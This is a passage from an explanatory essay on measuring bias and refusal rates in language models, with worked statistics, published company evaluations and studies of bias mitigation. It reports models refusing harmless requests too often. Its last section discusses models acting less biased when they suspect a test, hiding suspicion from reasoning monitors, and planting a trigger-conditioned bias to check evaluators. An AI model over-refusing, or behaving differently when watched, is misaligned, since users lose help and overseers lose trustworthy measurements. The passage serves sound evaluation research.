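The tolerance test rules out noise as the explanation for this mean, but it cannot rule out cancellation. The spread of the eight biases can show whether they cancel. Their root mean square is 13.4 points, and subtracting sampling error, as in the hiring experiment, only lowers it to 13.2.

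Counting the biased strata requires a tolerance for each one. The target refusal rates are 0% for harmless requests and 100% for harmful ones, so a single error proves that the model misses its target, which is too strict a test to be useful. An evaluator might instead accept an error rate of up to 5% in each stratum, where an error is a refused harmless request or an answered harmful one. The p-value is then the chance of seeing at least as many errors as were observed if the true error rate were 5%.

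| Stratum | Errors in 250 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Doses, harmless | 50 | below 0.0001 |
| Prescriptions, harmful | 50 | below 0.0001 |
| Interactions, harmful | 40 | below 0.0001 |
| Interactions, harmless | 35 | below 0.0001 |
| Prescriptions, harmless | 20 | 0.027 |
| Doses, harmful | 20 | 0.027 |
| Medical tests, harmless | 15 | 0.27 |
| Medical tests, harmful | 10 | 0.81 |

Eight tests give chance eight opportunities to produce a false alarm. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives 0.006 and leaves four strata. It limits the chance of making even one false accusation. False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of accusations that are false, which is how the hiring researchers decided which employers they could identify. The standard method, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from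 smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $k$ among $m$ tests for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

The sixth p-value, 0.027, is below its limit of 0.0375, but the seventh, 0.27, is far above its limit of 0.044, so the six strata with the smallest p-values count as discoveries. The evaluator can report that the model refuses too much in three of them and too little in the other three. The two strata about medical tests remain unresolved. Ten errors in 250 is a rate of 4%, but the true rate could still be above 5%.

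### Other weights, other wordings and a planted bias

Half of the requests in this test are harmful, which makes both kinds of error easy to measure but is unlike any real clinic. If 99% of real requests are harmless, the model refuses 12.8% of requests when it should refuse 1%, which is far too many. If criminals discover the service and 90% of requests become harmful, it refuses 80.4% when it should refuse 90%. The same behaviour therefore gives an aggregate of 0, +11.8 or −9.6 points, depending on the share of harmful requests. Reweighting the average can't determine how many refused patients are as bad as one forged prescription, so the evaluator should publish both error rates whatever the average is.

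Perturbing the prompts shows whether the balance holds outside the test. Suppose the evaluator adds an irrelevant paragraph about the hospital that runs the service. Refusals fall from 12% to 3% for harmless requests and from 88% to 67% for harmful ones. The overall rate drops from 50% to 35%, and the model no longer looks neutral. The evaluator has to compare this shift with the noise floor, which can be measured by simply rewording the prompts. A perturbation can also change answers in both directions without moving the average, so the evaluator should count the changes in each direction.

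An evaluator can check whether a test detects opposite biases by planting them. One easy way is to edit a copy of the recorded replies, replacing 25 answers to harmless questions about doses with refusals, and 25 refusals of harmful requests about doses with answers. The overall refusal rate stays at 50%, so a test that relies on it will miss the change, but a working breakdown should show each bias growing by 10 points.

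Edited replies test only the grading and the arithmetic. To test whether the requests can bring out a bias, the evaluator has to train a copy of the model to be biased or give it secret instructions to be biased. This takes more work, but a test that cannot find a deliberately planted bias is poor evidence that no bias exists.

### The price of a breakdown

If the evaluator runs the original requests and four perturbed versions, each twice, a person or a model has to grade 20,000 replies instead of 2,000.

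Comparisons between strata are also less precise than averages. Suppose an evaluator measures an effect, such as the gap in refusal rates between two groups of users, with a standard error of $s$. Splitting the data into two equal strata doubles the variance of the effect in each, to $2s^2$. The average and the difference of the two effects then have variances of

$$\frac{2s^2 + 2s^2}{4} = s^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2s^2 + 2s^2 = 4s^2.$$

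When requests are split evenly between two topics, the difference between the topics' effects has twice the standard error of the pooled effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting a difference as large as the pooled effect takes four times as much data, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as much. For a model that refuses about 10% of requests, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between two groups of users requires about 3,100 requests. The same chance of detecting a 3-point difference in that gap between two topics requires about 12,500.

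Complete cancellation takes less data to detect than these figures suggest. If the effect is $+b$ in one stratum and $-b$ in the other, the difference is $2b$ and its standard error is $2s$, so detecting it takes no more data than detecting a shared bias of $b$. More data is needed when the strata differ only moderately.

With many strata, the most biased one also looks worse than it is, because evaluators notice it partly for its bad luck. If a model is unbiased on 100 topics and each measurement has a standard error of 4 points, the largest apparent bias in either given direction will be about 10 points on average. When real biases exist, a standard correction shrinks each estimate towards the mean. Suppose the true biases average zero, are normally distributed and have a standard deviation of 3 points. The best guess for a topic measured at +12 is then

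$$12 \times \frac{3^2}{3^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.3.$$

Retesting the worst topics with new requests is simpler and requires no assumptions about how biases are distributed. An evaluator who publishes only the original +12 is likely to see it shrink when someone else repeats the test.

### Twelve languages without a reversal

Breaking down an average score is informative even when it reveals no opposite biases. In *BiasLab*, researchers asked ten models whether they agreed with a claim, such as that employers gain more from hiring younger workers, and whether they agreed with the reverse claim. They collected 43,200 answers using 30 variations of the surrounding instructions. The pooled results did not change direction across the twelve languages tested, and the largest difference between two languages was 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2.

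The languages agree on averages over the ten models, but a single model might still reverse direction between languages. On age, one model leaned very slightly towards younger workers while the pooled result favoured older ones, so the languages could all agree only if the researchers averaged over models before splitting the results by language. Repetition helps less with checking individual models than the number of answers suggests, because each model's 720 answers on a topic come from just 24 sentences, one claim and its mirror image in each language.

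Scores did cancel out between the two versions of a claim. The next table shows three models' published scores on age converted back into plain agreement, where negative numbers mean disagreement.

| | Agreement that younger workers are better | Agreement that older workers are better | Lean (+ towards younger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | −0.28 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | +0.07 |
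| LLaMA 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | −0.77 |

In *BiasLab*, eight of the ten models clearly rejected both claims, and only LLaMA clearly sided with older workers. The paper describes the reverse, with most models endorsing the claim about older workers and LLaMA rejecting both, but its published averages don't add up under that description. For the models other than LLaMA, the mirrored questions cancel a general tendency to disagree with such claims, as they are meant to. MiMo's score near zero is therefore what an even-handed model would produce, and does not hide opposite biases about age.

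The study also reports how often each model avoided taking a position, so readers can tell opinions that balance out from a refusal to give any. On age, GLM-4.7 Flash avoided taking a position 42% of the time, and the other models did so at most 10% of the time.

### What AI companies publish

Two leading companies have published tests of political even-handedness, and neither uses a signed average.

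Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help on opposite sides of an issue, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. According to Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grading model decides whether one reply is better or the two are similarly helpful. The published score is the share of pairs rated similarly helpful.

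| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

A high score cannot come from pairs that favour the left offsetting pairs that favour the right. But the score does not show which side the uneven pairs favour. The 34% of Llama's pairs that were uneven, about 460, could all favour one side or be split equally. The grader already chooses the better reply, so publishing the shares that favour each side would take almost no extra work. The score also weights all pairs equally, and Anthropic says that an ideal test might give more weight to topics that matter more to the public.

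The result also depends on the grader. GPT-5 agreed with the main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 92% of pairs, but graders can easily agree when most pairs are even-handed. A measure that corrects for this was only 0.55 out of 1. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated pairs as even-handed when one reply was much less persuasive or sounded neutral without doing what the user had asked.

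OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging in wording from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, or amplifying the user's slant.

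This scoring can detect a model that agrees with whoever is asking. Such a model would give liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives. A signed average over both would be close to zero, but OpenAI's score counts both as bias. OpenAI also publishes results by slant and by kind of bias, which show that its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but were less objective on charged ones, most of all on charged liberal ones. A single average over all 500 questions would have hidden this difference. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so their score is a better baseline than zero.

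OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

System cards, the test reports that accompany new models, contain similar scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes signed scores on the stereotype test BBQ. A positive score means that the model's answers lean towards the stereotype.

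| | Accuracy when the text gives the answer | Bias score | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | −0.91% | 100% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | −2.00% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | +1.77% | 98.6% | 0.55% |

The card does not break these scores down by attribute, such as age, race or disability. This hardly matters for ambiguous questions, because a model that is right almost every time has almost no wrong answers that could cancel out. It matters more when the text gives the answer, because Sonnet 5 got 27.6% of those questions wrong. If all of these errors were answers of "cannot be determined", BBQ's usual formula would allow biases of up to about 38 points in opposite directions on different attributes. The limit for Mythos 5.1 is about 11 points. Nothing suggests that biases that large exist, but the published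 averages cannot rule them out.

Unlike the results of the invented medical test, Anthropic's refusal results show the two kinds of error separately. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the new model responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions used in Anthropic's consumer app, it responded safely to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. These averages cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, so they can still hide poor results in one area. If the areas had equal weight, safe-response rates of about 97.6% in fifteen areas and 50% in the other would average roughly 94.67%.

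The card gives separate figures for only some areas. For suicide and self-harm, the model responded safely to 99.3% of single messages that posed a risk but handled only 60% (±14 points) of longer conversations appropriately. Adding the app's instructions raised the second figure to 94%. The two tests use different grading rules, so the size of the drop is approximate, but a developer who saw only the single-message result would have little reason to expect trouble in longer conversations.

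The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of the political pairs, compared with 94.9% for Claude Mythos 5. It attributes the improvement to two kinds of request: humorous political stories and attempts to persuade the user. Anthropic evidently has results by type of task, and publishing them all would show readers which types contain the remaining 23 or so uneven pairs.

### Training against an average

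Developers also use such scores to change their models. If the medical model refused 55% of requests and its developer trained it only to bring the rate down to 50%, it could reach that target by answering more of the harmful requests. Once the rate was 50%, the training would stop correcting the model, although it would still be making both kinds of mistake.

Training against one kind of bias can also affect others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, used four methods to try to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession in ten open models. They tested each of the 160 resulting interventions on all four kinds of bias. The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of cases. Of the 480 measurements of untargeted biases, 31.5% were significantly worse.

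These figures come from StereoSet's combined score, which also drops when a model becomes less coherent, so they do not show that stereotyping itself became worse in 31.5% of cases. If coherence falls from 90 to 85 while the model prefers the stereotype 60% of the time, the combined score drops from 72 to 68 with no change in bias. One intervention greatly reduced stereotyping on a kind of bias it had not targeted, but coherence fell by more than 20%. However, when Chand and colleagues looked at stereotype preferences alone, they again found many interventions that lowered the targeted preference and raised another.

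Noise probably accounts for some of the largest side effects. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations among untargeted kinds of bias, but it has only 78 items. If an intervention flipped a fifth of those answers at random, the share of stereotypical answers would typically move by about 5 points. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that small categories exaggerate changes.

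They also count any fall in the share of stereotypical answers as a success when they compare methods. By that rule, a model that moved from 50% to 40% would count as improved, even though it went from balance to a preference for anti-stereotypes. The most successful method, BiasEdit, lowered the share in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35 to 45% for the other three. It trains the model to assign equal probability to the stereotype and its opposite on each item, so opposite biases on different items cannot cancel out to meet the goal. But it also trained on StereoSet, which gave it an advantage over the methods that did not.

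A cautious developer could set targets for each stratum, keep some strata out of training, and repeat the whole breakdown afterwards. Chand and colleagues similarly recommend testing a changed model on biases nobody tried to change. Holding back strata extends the ordinary practice of holding back test data, but its value for this purpose is still unproven.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If it shows less bias when it suspects it is being tested, every stratum can look neutral even though the model is biased with real users.

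According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors typically read a model's written reasoning, which is also where an evaluator would look for signs that the model suspects a test. A model may not act on its suspicion, and a plain question about managers may arouse less of it than a staged temptation to misbehave. But the distortion could be large. Suppose a model has a 10-point bias only when it suspects nothing, and it suspects a test in 95% of test cases and 5% of real conversations. The test would show a bias of 0.5 points, while the bias in use would be 9.5 points.

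An evaluator could compare the cases in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not. If the model voiced suspicion in 95% of 2,000 requests, only about 100 would be left in the second group, too few for a precise estimate. Those requests would also tend to look more natural, so any difference might come from the requests rather than the suspicion. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

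Randomising the realism of the test avoids comparing unlike requests. The evaluator sends the same requests in a bare form and in a realistic setting, with a company's actual instructions, earlier messages and working files, then measures suspicion and bias in each. A bias that grows as suspicion falls is a warning but not proof, because realistic details can change a model's answers for other reasons, as employer details did in résumé screening. Using several settings that differ in realism but not in relevant content would make the comparison more convincing.

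Testing on real conversations avoids artificial prompts, and OpenAI's estimate from ChatGPT traffic shows that a company can grade such conversations on a large scale. But real users seldom send matched requests from opposite sides, the right answer is often unknown, and detecting rare failures takes enormous samples. Outside evaluators usually have no access to this data.

A developer could also plant a bias in a copy of the model by training it to be biased only when its input contains no sign of a test, then give the copy to evaluators who don't know what to look for. If they report a score near zero, their test cannot detect this kind of bias, and the same score from the original model shows only how it behaves when its input contains signs of a test.
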